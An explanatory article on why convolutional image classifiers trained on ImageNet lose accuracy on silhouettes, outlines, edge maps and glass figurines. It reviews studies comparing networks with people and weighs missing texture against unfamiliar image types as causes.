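# Why image classifiers fail on silhouettes and outlines

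## How image classifiers work and what silhouettes and outlines leave out

An image classifier is a program that names what a picture shows. From 2012 on, the most accurate classifiers were convolutional networks (CNNs), which learn from labelled photographs, and by 2015 the best of them made fewer errors on the field's main test than a trained person. But the same networks lose much of their accuracy on black silhouettes, outline drawings and photographs of glass figurines. These pictures show an object's shape without its usual surface, and people name them with little trouble. Vision researchers have used this difference between networks and people to find out which properties of an object a network depends on.

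The labelled photographs come from ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million images that crowdsourced workers sorted into over 20,000 categories. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly competition that grew out of it and drew more than fifty institutions. An ImageNet classifier is a network trained on the photographs used in that competition, about 1.2 million images labelled with 1,000 categories.

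### From pixels to 1,000 probabilities

A colour picture enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. At a common size of 224 by 224 pixels, that makes about 150,000 numbers. The first layer of a CNN consists of filters, which are small grids of weights, say 3 by 3. At every position in the picture, the network multiplies the pixels under the filter by the weights, adds up the products and replaces a negative sum with zero. A filter with positive weights on its left side and negative ones on its right gives large outputs along some vertical edges and zero on a blank surface. The outputs at all positions form a feature map, a grid that shows where the filter's pattern occurs.

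The next layer applies its own filters to the feature maps of the first, so it can detect combinations of edges, such as corners. A pooling step between some of the layers keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Pooling shrinks the maps and makes the result less sensitive to small shifts, as LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) explain in their *Nature* review of deep learning.

Each number in a feature map can be affected by a patch of the original picture called its receptive field. With 3-by-3 filters, this patch is 3 pixels wide in the first layer, 5 in the second and 7 in the third, and it grows twice as fast after each pooling step that halves the maps. Close to the output, it can cover the whole picture. A deep CNN can therefore relate a bear's head to its hind legs, though training may not lead it to do so.

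The last layer produces one score z for each of the 1,000 labels, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into positive probabilities that add up to 1: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Before training, the weights are arbitrary and so are the probabilities. A training program then compares the output for each photograph with the correct label, changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. Nothing in this procedure specifies which properties of the picture should matter, so a polar bear's fur, the line of its back and the snow behind it can all shape the weights if they help predict the label.

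LeCun and colleagues show one network's output for a photograph of a Samoyed, a fluffy white dog. The highest-scoring labels were, in order, Samoyed, papillon, Pomeranian, Arctic fox, Eskimo dog, white wolf and Siberian husky. Top-1 accuracy is the share of pictures for which the first label is right, as it was here. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the right label is among the first five. If the same output had come from a photograph of an Eskimo dog, it would have counted as wrong for top-1 accuracy and right for top-5. If the photograph had shown a white wolf, the correct label would have ranked sixth, so the output would have counted as wrong for both.

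The correct label's rank is useful for silhouettes and outlines because it separates a near miss from a complete failure. If a network ordered its 1,000 labels at random, the correct one would rank 500.5 on average. If it spread probability evenly, each label would get 0.1%. For an ordinary photograph, the correct label usually gets 90% or more, according to *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (Baker, Lu and colleagues, 2018), one of the main studies of silhouettes and outlines.

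Most researchers prefer the top-5 measure because ImageNet's labels are so specific that people sometimes cannot tell them apart, according to *Ristretto* (2016), a thesis on simplifying CNNs. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the competition's winning top-5 error as 28.2% in 2010. The error fell to 16.4% in 2012 with AlexNet, an eight-layer CNN, and to 3.57% in 2015 with ResNet, a much deeper one. The textbook puts a trained person's error at about 5%. Silhouette studies have most often used AlexNet, the 19-layer VGG-19 and a 50-layer version of ResNet.

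ImageNet has separate labels for brown, black, polar and sloth bears, but it is hard to tell a brown bear from a black one by silhouette. Some studies avoid this problem by merging labels. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2018) sorted the networks' answers into 16 everyday categories, such as bear, bottle and truck. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (Cutler, Baumel and colleagues, 2026) used ten, and its "bear" category includes the koala and the giant panda. Random answers would be right about 6% of the time with 16 equal categories and 10% of the time with ten, so accuracies from these studies can't be compared directly with those based on all 1,000 labels.

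### Five pictures of a bear

Suppose someone photographs a brown bear in a meadow and makes four simpler pictures from the photograph: a greyscale version, an edge map, a silhouette and an outline.

| Picture | Colour | Texture | Shading | Inner edges | Background | Difference between inside and outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | kept | kept | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| Greyscale | removed | kept | kept | kept | kept | kept |
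| Edge map | removed | mostly removed | removed | kept, as lines | kept as lines, unless cut out first | mostly removed |
| Silhouette | removed | removed | removed | removed | removed | kept, as black on white |
| Outline | removed | removed | removed | removed | removed | removed |

Converting an image to greyscale removes colour and very little else. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) used two measures of texture and two of shape, and all four stayed close to their values for the colour originals.

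An edge map is a line picture that software computes from the photograph. Geirhos and colleagues slightly blurred a greyscale version and then ran the Canny algorithm, a standard method that draws a thin line wherever brightness changes sharply. The bear's eye and muzzle survive as lines, as does the edge of a near leg against a far one, but the blur removes most of the fur. A coarser pattern with sharp borders, such as a zebra's stripes, would still fill the edge map with lines, so an edge map can contain texture.

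A silhouette fills the region the object covers with black and leaves the rest white. Geirhos and colleagues made theirs with tracing software, then had to check every picture by hand, because you need to know what the object is to tell that a car's wheel should be black and the hole of a doughnut should not. A silhouette therefore adds some information that the photograph lacks, since it marks which pixels belong to the object. Baker and colleagues took their silhouettes from drawings on the internet, and these had already lost some fine detail of the contour before any network processed them.

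An outline of a bear keeps only the boundary, as a thin line. The image is white on both sides of the line, so no pixel marks the enclosed area as the bear's body. People take a closed line as the edge of the thing inside it, but Baker and colleagues see no obvious way for a CNN to represent which side a border belongs to. Outlines also differ from silhouettes in the local patterns that reach the CNN's filters. The edge of a silhouette is a single step from white to black, whereas a drawn line goes from white to black and back to white within a few pixels, even when both follow the same curve.

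Glass figurines do not fit into the table, because a photograph of a glass bear has its own shading, highlights and inner edges. It shows the texture of glass instead of fur, which may lead a classifier to labels such as "goblet" or "vase".

The silhouette row marks five properties as "removed", and texture is only one of them. Shading and inner edges also carry information about shape, so any loss of accuracy on silhouettes may not come from missing texture alone. Geirhos and colleagues define object shape as the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including those inside the silhouette. By that definition, the black bear has already lost part of its shape.

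Cutler and colleagues measured how much shading helps networks and people recognize shapes. They rendered 100 computer models of objects in ten categories from twelve directions each, and covered them with the surfaces of other objects so that texture would not help in naming the shape. They made two versions of every picture, one flat and one with shading and the shadows that parts of the object cast on each other. Five networks named the shape with an average accuracy of 46% with shading and 35% without. People told to name the shape scored 92% with shading and 87% without. In a second experiment, removing the shading lowered people's accuracy from 94% to 85% for unusual viewpoints, such as an animal seen from behind, but left it at 95% for ordinary viewpoints.

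The networks showed the opposite pattern, gaining more from shading at ordinary viewpoints (12 points) than at unusual ones (8 points). Cutler and colleagues conclude that people use shading to work out an object's form, while for networks it is one more surface pattern that resembles the training photographs. That conclusion is less certain than the 11-point drop itself. Because texture was held fixed, the drop shows that missing texture is not the only reason networks fail on silhouettes.

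### Texture, local shape and global shape

Texture is surface pattern whose statistics are roughly the same across a region. On a bear's flank, for example, one small patch of fur has about the same mix of colours and edge directions as the next. Local shape is the form of a small part or piece of contour, such as the curve of an ear, a claw or the handle of a mug. Global shape is the overall arrangement of the parts and contours. Baker and colleagues give the example of a shark, whose fin and tail are locally much like the wings and tail of an aeroplane. People do not confuse the two because the parts are arranged differently.

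One can also define texture by the correlations between the feature maps in a layer of a CNN, as Leon Gatys, Alexander Ecker and Matthias Bethge did in *Texture synthesis using convolutional neural networks* (2015). These correlations form a table called a Gram matrix, with entries Gᵢⱼ = Σₓ Fᵢ(x)Fⱼ(x), where Fᵢ(x) is the value of map i at position x. An entry is large when the patterns that maps i and j detect tend to occur in the same places. Because each sum runs over all positions, the table records which patterns occur together but not where. Cutting the picture of the flank into pieces and shuffling them would hardly change the table.

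Even this definition does not sharply separate texture from shape. In deeper layers, each Fᵢ(x) depends on a wider patch of the picture, which may contain a whole ear or eye. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge found that their texture descriptions make the identity of objects more explicit with each layer.

Texture and shape can be hard to separate. A photograph filled with bottles has roughly the same statistics everywhere, so by the definition it is a texture, yet each bottle in it still has a shape, with a neck, shoulders and a flat base. Geirhos and colleagues needed pictures of texture alone for all 16 of their categories. They could use patches of skin or fur for animals, but for bottles and other man-made objects they used photographs crowded with many copies of the object. A network that classifies one of these photographs as "bottle" may be responding to glass and repetition, or to the bottle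 outline that appears dozens of times.

Some ImageNet labels have the same ambiguity. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) describes a test in which researchers cut photographs into a grid and shuffled the squares, which breaks up shape. Classification accuracy fell sharply for most categories, but unusually little for some, including corn, stone wall, spider's web, guacamole and bookstall, which all consist largely of one repeated element.

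Local and global shape also have no clear boundary between them, because no fixed size separates a small piece of contour from a large one. Researchers have to choose that size in each experiment, using the width of a grid square or of a receptive field.

### Two expectations about what networks learn

In the mid-2010s, the usual account was that a CNN recognizes objects by combining edges into larger shapes. LeCun and colleagues described a network whose first layer detects edges and whose second detects small arrangements of edges. The third may assemble these into parts of familiar objects, and later layers detect objects as combinations of parts. In the same year, the neuroscientist Kriegeskorte wrote that a network "acquires complex knowledge about the kinds of shapes associated with each category". Geirhos and colleagues quoted both and named this view the shape hypothesis.

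There was evidence that CNNs use shape. Techniques that visualise what drives a unit in a late layer often highlighted parts of objects. Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, found that CNNs could name a fair number of silhouettes. They also tested nine invented shapes that varied in their overall proportions and in whether they were spiky, smooth or made of cubes. People grouped the shapes by spikiness or smoothness and ignored the proportions, and the networks' outputs fell into similar groups. These results show that CNNs register some kind of shape, but not that they use the arrangement of a whole object. Spikes and smooth bumps are local features, and a unit that responds to a wheel need not depend on where the wheel is.

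Other results suggested that CNNs recognize objects more by texture than by global shape, an idea Geirhos and colleagues called the texture hypothesis. CNNs could still classify images whose overall layout had been scrambled but whose texture remained, and they did badly on sketches. A simple classifier given only the Gram matrices described above did almost as well on ImageNet as the full network that produced them. Some networks whose receptive fields never grew beyond a small patch also did surprisingly well. These last two results show that a classifier can label most ImageNet photographs without using global shape, but they don't show whether an ordinary CNN, which has access to global shape, also does without it.

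The two hypotheses are not exact opposites, despite their names. The texture hypothesis compares texture with global shape, so a network that relied mainly on local shapes, such as ears, handles and corners, would fit neither well.

Ordinary photographs cannot show whether a classifier relies on a bear's shape or its fur, because the two nearly always appear together. Silhouettes and outlines keep the shape and remove the fur. People can recognise line drawings and cave paintings thousands of years old, so such pictures must still contain enough information to name the object. Baker and colleagues illustrate this with two images of a bear. One is a black silhouette with a simplified contour and no background. The other is a photograph that keeps the fur and the setting but has its parts scrambled, and it is much harder to recognise. If CNNs recognise objects by shape as people do, they should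 be able to recognise the silhouette. Many neuroscientists were using CNNs as models of human vision at the time, which was another reason to test this.

People don't recognise silhouettes easily under all conditions, though. Kubilius and colleagues showed people drawings of 61 common objects for a tenth of a second each and asked them to choose from 657 names. Participants were nearly perfect on the coloured drawings, slightly worse on greyscale versions and considerably worse on silhouettes.

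## How far accuracy falls on silhouettes, outlines and glass figures

Kubilius and colleagues tested people and three networks on their 61 drawings: VGG-19, CaffeNet (a close copy of AlexNet) and GoogLeNet, the top network in the 2014 ImageNet competition. The drawings come from a set of 260 everyday objects that psychologists have used for decades, and the researchers kept only the objects whose names exactly match an ImageNet label. They left out the apple, for example, because the closest label is "Granny Smith", and a network trained on green apples might label a red one a peach.

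The networks classified 80–90% of the coloured drawings correctly, and GoogLeNet did as well as people. Removing the colour lowered accuracy by about 15 points, to about 70%. Filling the drawings in with black lowered it by another 30 points, to about 40%.

An accuracy of 40% is far above chance, since the networks had to choose from 61 labels and random guessing would have been right less than 2% of the time. But the short list also made the task easier. Kubilius and colleagues point out that it is much easier to recognize an iron if you don't know about hats. People had far more names to choose from and still did better than the networks, which were about 20% behind them on silhouettes.

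The people also scored well short of perfect, partly because the researchers filled in every hole in the silhouettes, so that a doughnut became a disc. They took this procedure from *Identification of everyday objects on the basis of silhouette and outline versions* (Wagemans, De Winter and colleagues, 2008), for which many people tried to name such pictures. Some objects were recognized by everyone and some by no one, with a wide range in between. An average score on silhouettes, for people or networks, therefore depends heavily on which objects the researchers picked.

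The three networks tended to succeed on the silhouettes that more people recognized. Some of their errors were understandable, such as "grasshopper" for a bee, but others, such as "whistle" for a lion, were not. Kubilius and colleagues took the 40% accuracy as evidence that networks learn something general about shape, because the networks had trained on photographs and a silhouette contains little information besides shape.

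### The same contour, filled and unfilled

After finding almost no correct answers on glass figures and outlines, Baker and colleagues tested whether an earlier result of 40% accuracy on silhouettes would hold up. They showed VGG-19 and AlexNet 40 black silhouettes, 20 of animals and 20 of artefacts (manufactured objects), and let the networks use all 1,000 labels. VGG-19 ranked the correct label first for 12 silhouettes (30%) and in its top five for another eight. Its 30% is not far from the earlier 40%, given how many more labels there were. White or red figures on other backgrounds gave worse results.

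The table shows all four of the paper's tests on pictures without the object's normal surface. A dash means the paper's text doesn't give the number.

| Pictures | Number | VGG-19: correct label first | VGG-19: correct label in top five | AlexNet: correct label in top five | Mean rank of correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black silhouettes | 40 | 12 | 20 | 15 | – |
| Outlines of those silhouettes | 40 | – | 3 | – | – |
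| Outlines from the internet | 40 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 328 |
| Glass figures | 20 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 162.6 |

The most informative comparison is between the first two rows. Baker and colleagues traced the boundary of each silhouette and tested VGG-19 on the resulting outline. The number of objects whose correct label appeared in the top five fell from 20 to 3, although the objects, poses and contours were the same in both tests. A person who can recognize a trombone from its silhouette can also recognize it from its outline. So most of VGG-19's success on silhouettes depended on having a dark region against a light one.

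The wrong answers on silhouettes are as informative as the score. AlexNet's first choice for a lion was "goose", with more than twice the probability of any other label. A network might miss the lion because the drawing shows it from an angle that is rare in the training photographs, but that would not explain why it so strongly favored "goose". VGG-19's first choice for a porcupine was "bald eagle", followed by labels that included "vulture" and "ostrich". It also mistook an electric guitar for a shovel, a hatchet or an assault rifle, which at least resemble a guitar in having a long thin part and a wide one.

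VGG-19 assigned the correct label a probability of 0.03% for the simplified bear from the previous section. Its top five labels included "warplane", "stretcher" and "studio couch", but no other four-legged mammal. The drawing has straight lines in place of most of the bear's curves, and Baker and colleagues suspect that these led the network to manufactured objects. A few other errors, such as "academic gown" and "mortarboard", seem to come from the colour alone, since both objects are usually black.

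VGG-19 had the correct label in its top five for 13 of 20 artefacts and 7 of 20 animals. With so few pictures, a gap at least this wide would occur by chance about one time in nine even if the two groups were equally hard. The gap was wider when the researchers filled the shapes with the textures of other objects, but this was not an independent test because it used the same shapes. Baker and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the gap. Many artefacts have a distinctive part, like the claw of a hammer or the long tubes of a trombone, whereas most animals have similar parts and differ in proportions, such as neck length relative to the body. Both groups have exceptions, including animals with distinctive parts, such as a ram's horns or a flamingo's legs. Animals' outlines also change when they move, so they may be a less reliable guide during training.

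### Envelopes, corkscrews and glass pianos

The other set of outlines, again 20 animals and 20 artefacts, came from the internet. People named all of them correctly, even when the researchers mixed them in with photographs so that nobody could get used to line drawings. Neither network's top label was correct for any of the 40.

Both of VGG-19's top-five successes depended on lenient scoring. Its labels included "wine bottle" for a beer bottle and "cup" for a coffee mug, and Baker and colleagues counted both as correct because the shapes are so similar. Its top label for the mug was "sunglass", possibly because the rim of a pair of sunglasses curves like the handle of a mug.

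Two labels came up often, whatever the outline showed. "Envelope" was the first or second choice for 14 of the 40 pictures and in the top five for 19. "Corkscrew" was the first or second choice for 10 and in the top five for 15. The envelope labels make some sense, since a photograph of a white envelope with black writing also shows thin black lines on a white surface. Baker and colleagues have no explanation for the corkscrew labels.

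Other frequent errors were "hook", "safety pin" and "syringe", which suggest that the network may have responded to the drawn line as if it were a thin object. This can't fully explain the network's responses, because the outlines of a bottle and a mug contain no thin black object, and it still came close to the right label for both.

Baker and colleagues collected 20 photographs of real glass figurines, half of them animals and nearly all on a plain background. Many of the networks' answers were names of glass or metal kitchenware. The top five answers for the peacock included "water jug" and "pitcher". "Cup" and "hourglass" were common errors for both networks. Some answers are hard to connect with either the shape or the material, such as "web site" for a goose, "oxygen mask" for an otter and "chain" for a fox.

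AlexNet had no correct label in its top five for any figurine. VGG-19 had the correct label in its top five for two of them. It ranked "great white shark" fourth with 2.58% for one, and "grand piano" second with 20.58% for the other, behind "radio telescope" with 53.07%. The researchers wondered whether VGG-19 had recognized the piano by its keys, but it still did well after they covered or blurred them. They then tried five more glass pianos, and VGG-19 failed on every one. Since all six had the general shape of a grand piano, something else in the first photograph must have helped.

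VGG-19 labelled the glass tiger "Egyptian cat", but it also gave that label to the glass elephant, with a higher probability. The tiger's label alone is therefore weak evidence that the network had picked up the shape of a cat.

### How to read a mean rank of 328

Baker and colleagues also reported a mean rank of 209 for the correct label on silhouettes filled with another object's texture. This is the average of 86.7 for artefacts and 330.5 for animals. People sometimes misquote it as the result for plain black silhouettes. For those, the paper reports top-five scores instead, and half of the correct labels ranked in the top five.

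The mean rank of the correct label for the internet outlines was 328, presumably for VGG-19, since the paper mostly reports the better of the two networks. Random orders would almost never produce a mean this good. In a random order, the correct label is equally likely to land in any place from 1 to 1,000, so its expected rank is 500.5, with a standard deviation of √((1000² − 1)/12), or about 289. For an average over 40 pictures, the standard error is 289/√40, or about 46. The observed mean is 172.5 places better than 500.5, or about 3.8 standard errors. The same calculation for the 20 glass figures gives a standard error of 65 and a difference of 5.2 standard errors.

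The order of the labels was not random, but that doesn't show that the network recognized anything about the objects. Suppose a network produced the same list for every outline, with envelopes, corkscrews and other simple household things near the top and rare kinds of fungus near the bottom. If researchers tested it on outlines of common objects, many of the correct labels would be in the upper part of the list. The mean rank of the correct labels would therefore be well below 500, even though the network had ignored the differences between the pictures.

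For each outline, Baker and colleagues compared the probability of the correct label with the average probability of the labels of the 19 other test objects of the same kind (animals or artefacts). If the outline of a camel raised the probability of "camel", that label should usually beat the average. The correct label did so for 12 of the 20 animals and 10 of the 20 artefacts. For the glass figures, it beat the average of the nine others for 3 of 10 animals and 5 of 10 artefacts. Baker and colleagues took one half as the chance level and concluded that the correct labels did no better than the others.

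On that reading, the advantage in mean rank probably comes from the labels that the network favours for any picture of this type. But one half is too high a benchmark, because a single large probability can pull the average above nearly every label. If one of 20 labels gets 2% and the other 19 get 0.01% each, only one of the 20 is above the average of the rest. A label chosen at random would beat the average less than half the time, so 22 out of 40 may be a sign that the outlines had some small effect on the correct label. Comparing the correct label with the median of the others would have avoided this problem.

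Even if there was such an effect, it was too weak to be of practical use, because the network ranked the correct answer only 328th.

### Why most labels get less than 0.1%

Baker and colleagues also counted how often the correct label got a probability below 0.1%, which is an even share among all the labels. This happened for 28 of the 40 outlines with VGG-19 and 35 with AlexNet, and for 15 of the 20 glass figures with VGG-19 and 18 with AlexNet. They describe these probabilities as below chance, which sounds as if the networks had ruled out the correct label.

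But most labels get less than 0.1% on most pictures. When a network gives 90% to the right label for an ordinary photograph, the other 999 labels share 10%, an average of about 0.01% each. The average was higher for the glass piano, because "radio telescope" and "grand piano" together took only 73.65%. That left 26.35% for the other 998 labels, an average of 0.026% each.

The softmax formula makes this concentration hard to avoid because it uses the exponential of each score. A label whose score is 3 points lower than another's gets about one-twentieth of the probability. "Radio telescope" got 53.07%, about 530 times the even share of 0.1%. The natural logarithm of 530 is about 6.3, so any label that scored more than 6.3 points below "radio telescope" got less than 0.1%, even if it ranked well above the middle of the list.

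Whether it is bad for the correct label to get less than 0.1% on 28 of the 40 outlines depends on how many of the 1,000 labels got more than 0.1% for each outline. If 150 did, for instance, a randomly chosen label would fall below 0.1% for about 34 of the 40, so 28 would be slightly better than chance. The paper lists only the top five labels and the correct one, which doesn't show how many labels passed 0.1%, so the correct label's ranks are better evidence here.

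### People and networks on the same pictures

Geirhos and colleagues came closer than the studies above to giving people and networks the same task. They started with 160 colour photographs of single objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 categories, and turned them into greyscale pictures, silhouettes and edge maps. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern meant to interrupt further processing. They then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Ten people took the silhouette test and ten others took the edge-map test. All of them had first practised on ordinary photographs and seen one example of the altered pictures.

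Geirhos and colleagues tested AlexNet, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, a version of VGG-19 with three fewer layers. The accuracies are percentages taken from a chart in their paper.

| Pictures | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour photographs | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Greyscale | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| Silhouettes | 44 | 49 | 48 | 54 | 75 |
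| Edge maps | 40 | 28 | 24 | 18 | 87 |

The four networks score 100% on colour photographs because the researchers replaced any photograph that at least one of them got wrong. The lower rows therefore show how the networks did on altered versions of pictures they had all named correctly. Removing colour made almost no difference, whereas it lowered accuracy by 15 points on the drawings of Kubilius and colleagues. Colour may matter more in a drawing because a drawing has less texture to begin with, although having only 16 categories also makes small losses less visible.

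People lost 24 points on silhouettes and the networks lost between 46 and 56. People found these pictures difficult too, at least when they saw each one for a fifth of a second. The edge maps are more revealing because people's and networks' scores changed in opposite directions. People did 12 points better on edge maps than on silhouettes, presumably because an edge map keeps the inner lines, such as the spokes of a wheel or the keys of a keyboard. ResNet-50 did 36 points worse. An edge map normally contains the outer boundary as well as inner lines, so missing contours can't explain that loss. This fits with VGG-19's drop from 20 correct labels to 3 when Baker and colleagues replaced filled shapes with lines.

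In the table, the network that did best on silhouettes did worst on edge maps, and the oldest network did best on edge maps. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) tested 17 networks on the same silhouettes and edge maps, and its results don't support a general rule that more accurate networks are worse at reading lines. DenseNet-201, which has 201 layers, did best on edge maps, with 38%. AlexNet got 29% this time instead of 40%, possibly because the two studies took it from different software libraries. That change is a reason not to make too much of ten-point differences between networks.

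The gap between networks and people is much more secure. On silhouettes, the 17 networks ranged from 24% to 56%, and the ten people from 64% to 85%. On edge maps, the networks ranged from 14% to 38%, and the people from 61% to 96%. The best network was below the worst person in both tests. (The paper's text gives the networks' average on silhouettes as 54%, but the scores in its own table average 45%.)

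Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann mainly wanted to know whether people and networks fail on the same pictures. Two observers who are both right most of the time will often agree by chance, so the researchers corrected for this with Cohen's kappa, κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement), where agreement means that both are right or both are wrong. If a person is right on 75% of the silhouettes, a network is right on 50%, and their errors are unrelated, both should be right on 37.5% of the pictures and both wrong on 12.5%, so the expected agreement is 50%. If they actually agree on 60%, κ is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and 1 means that they fail on exactly the same pictures.

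On edge maps, κ between networks and people was close to zero, and it was no higher for networks with better ImageNet accuracy. A network was hardly more likely to get a drawing right if most people found it easy. On silhouettes, κ rose with ImageNet accuracy, which accounted for about a quarter of the variation. This agrees with Kubilius and colleagues' earlier finding that networks tend to get the easier silhouettes right. The better networks therefore came somewhat closer to people on silhouettes, both in how many they got right and in which ones, but made no such progress on edge maps.

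The networks agreed with each other more than people did. On edge maps, κ reached 0.79 for DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which have 121 and 18 layers and connect them quite differently. The two networks may respond to the same features of a drawing, but a shared bias towards certain answers could also raise κ. For example, two networks that labelled every edge map "knife" would be right on the same ten pictures and wrong on the same 150, so their κ would be exactly 1. In either case, 17 networks that fail on the same pictures are much weaker evidence about CNNs in general than 17 independent tests would be.

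## Whether the cause is missing texture or an unfamiliar kind of picture

The usual explanation for these losses is that the networks had recognized the original photographs by texture. Networks name photographs of objects correctly but fail on many silhouettes and outlines, which keep the object's shape but remove its texture. This explanation assumes that the missing texture is the only change that matters to a network.

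Missing texture may not be the only cause of these failures, because a silhouette differs from a photograph in other ways. It also lacks shading, inner edges and a background, and with only two shades instead of thousands, it looks like very few of the photographs in ImageNet. Training on photographs therefore does little to correct a classifier's wrong answers for flat black shapes or thin lines on white.

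A network could therefore fail on silhouettes even if it recognized photographed objects entirely by shape. Its filters might detect the line of a bear's back from the soft change between fur and sky, for example, and respond differently to a hard black edge. The silhouette would still contain the information the network needs, but in a form absent from its training images. Geirhos and colleagues raised this objection to their own results on silhouettes and edge maps. They noted that CNNs tend to cope badly with large changes in image statistics, so they based their main conclusion on cue-conflict images, which look more like photographs.

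Both explanations may be partly right, since removing texture is one way of making a picture unfamiliar.

### The same shapes in black, white and red

Baker and colleagues tested their 40 silhouettes in three colour schemes. VGG-19 had the correct label in its top five for 20 of the black figures on white, 9 of the red figures on white and 7 of the white figures on black. The contours were the same each time and none of the figures had texture, so missing texture can't explain why the number of correct answers fell by more than half.

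Chance is not a good explanation either. Even if the network had got all seven of the objects it recognised in white wrong in black, the assumption most favourable to chance, a split of 20 to 7 would come up only about one time in fifty.

Baker and colleagues suggest two reasons why the network did better on black silhouettes. More of the objects in ImageNet are typically black than white or red, and any object looks dark when photographed against a bright light or a sunset. Some training photographs therefore resemble black silhouettes. The network also seems to use colour as evidence for particular labels. It recognized a black cannon but not a red one, for which its top five labels included "fire engine".

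The red figures are the cleaner comparison because only the figure changed colour. The white figures also had a black background, which reverses the contrast at every edge. A filter that gives a large output where light changes to dark gives zero where dark changes to light, so the same contour reaches the later layers through different feature maps.

A reported accuracy for silhouettes is therefore an accuracy for silhouettes of one colour. If Baker and colleagues had used only white figures, they would have reported 7 out of 40 correct and might have found almost no sign that the network used shape.

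### Outlines and the problem of figure and ground

Missing texture also can't explain the drop from 20 correct labels to 3 when black figures became outlines, because the black figures had no texture either. The network may be failing to work out which side of the line belongs to the object, a step psychologists call figure-ground assignment. It may then treat the line itself as the object, which would explain answers such as "hook" and "safety pin".

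Baker and colleagues' outlines of a tandem bicycle and a trombone also don't seem to fit this explanation. VGG-19 misclassified both, but it gave each correct label a probability much higher than 0.1%. These outlines are weaker counterexamples than the bottle and the mug because bicycles and trombones consist largely of thin tubes.

Real objects have no line drawn around them, so recognizing an object from its outline is a separate skill. Baker and colleagues accept that a system could recognize shapes from the edges of surfaces and still fail on outlines. A network's failure on outlines is therefore poor evidence about how it recognizes photographs.

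Difficulty separating figure from ground may also explain why silhouettes were easier for the networks than glass figurines. Every edge in a silhouette is part of the object's boundary, whereas a glass figurine also has edges from highlights and reflections. A network that can't tell these from the boundary will respond to both. Silhouettes, glass figurines and outlines all lack the object's normal texture, so the differences between their scores must have another cause.

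### Unfamiliar pictures that keep their texture

One way to separate the two explanations is to test networks on pictures that are as unusual as silhouettes but keep their texture. High accuracy would suggest that networks fail on silhouettes because texture is missing, while low accuracy would show that unfamiliarity alone can cause similar failures.

A photographic negative keeps the shapes and surface patterns of the original but swaps light with dark and each colour with its opposite, so it comes fairly close to testing the effect of unfamiliarity alone. In *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. It classified about 92% of new photographs correctly, 87.7% of greyscale versions and 62.8% of negatives. Turning the photographs into negatives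 therefore lowered accuracy by about 29 percentage points, compared with about 4 for removing the colour.

Two filters that altered the texture of the photographs lowered the network's accuracy to 62.4% and 43.0%. The first drop was about as large as the drop with negatives, and the second was considerably larger.

These figures don't show how much of the drop in accuracy on silhouettes comes from unfamiliarity. The network had learned ten categories from small photographs, not ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and nobody has measured whether a negative differs as much from the network's training photographs as a silhouette does from ImageNet's. Pale fur with dark gaps is also arguably a different texture from dark fur with pale gaps. But the experiment shows that changing the kind of picture can greatly reduce a network's accuracy even when the object's shape and surface detail remain.

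The texture pictures that Geirhos and colleagues used can't show whether networks fail on silhouettes because the texture is missing or because the kind of picture is unfamiliar. Their networks recognized nearly all of these close-ups of skin, fur and crowded objects, but the researchers had kept only the ones that all four networks got right. A close-up of elephant skin is also a photograph, so it is far more familiar to the networks than a silhouette.

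### Training networks on drawings

Another approach is to train a network on drawings and then test it on new ones. *Sketch-a-Net that Beats Humans* (2015) describes a network that was trained on sketches and outscored people by 1.8% at recognizing a large collection of them. Neural networks can therefore learn to recognize line drawings without photographic texture. But this result doesn't show why networks trained on photographs fail on sketches.

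To tell these two causes apart, researchers can retrain part of a photograph-trained network on drawings. Wang and colleagues provided a suitable collection, ImageNet-Sketch, which has about 51,000 black-and-white drawings, roughly 50 for each of ImageNet's 1,000 labels. They built it to test how well classifiers cope with a new kind of picture, and made it about as large as the set of photographs normally used to test ImageNet classifiers.

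Singer, Seeliger and colleagues (2022), in *From photos to sketches*, used it for training instead. Their test pictures showed 42 objects in three forms: a photograph without its background, a line drawing with nearly the same contours, and a sketch with less detail and some distorted contours and proportions. A professional artist made the drawings and sketches. VGG-16 was correct if its top label out of 1,000 was the object's name or something more specific, such as a breed for "dog". Online participants typed a one-word name.

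The researchers took a VGG-16 network trained on photographs, left its first ten layers unchanged and retrained the last six on ImageNet-Sketch. They also tested a version trained on stylised photographs, in which the surface patterns come from randomly chosen paintings. The table gives the percentage correct.

| | Photographs | Drawings | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 trained on photographs | 79 | 14 | 2 |
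| VGG-16 trained on stylised photographs | 79 | 50 | 14 |
| VGG-16 trained on photographs, then partly retrained on drawings | 86 | 79 | 21 |
| People | 97 | 96 | 90 |

Retraining raised accuracy on drawings from 14% to 79%, the score the original network had reached on photographs. It used about 4% as many drawings as there are photographs in ImageNet's training set. The test drawings still lacked most of the texture, so what remained must have been enough for the network to name most of the objects. The first ten layers didn't change, so the features they had learned from photographs were good enough for drawings, and the failure arose in the later layers, which connect those features to labels.

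This supports the idea that unfamiliarity was a large part of the problem, but it doesn't show that the original network made no use of texture. A network that had relied on fur could have learned during retraining to rely on lines instead, so practice with drawings should help under either explanation.

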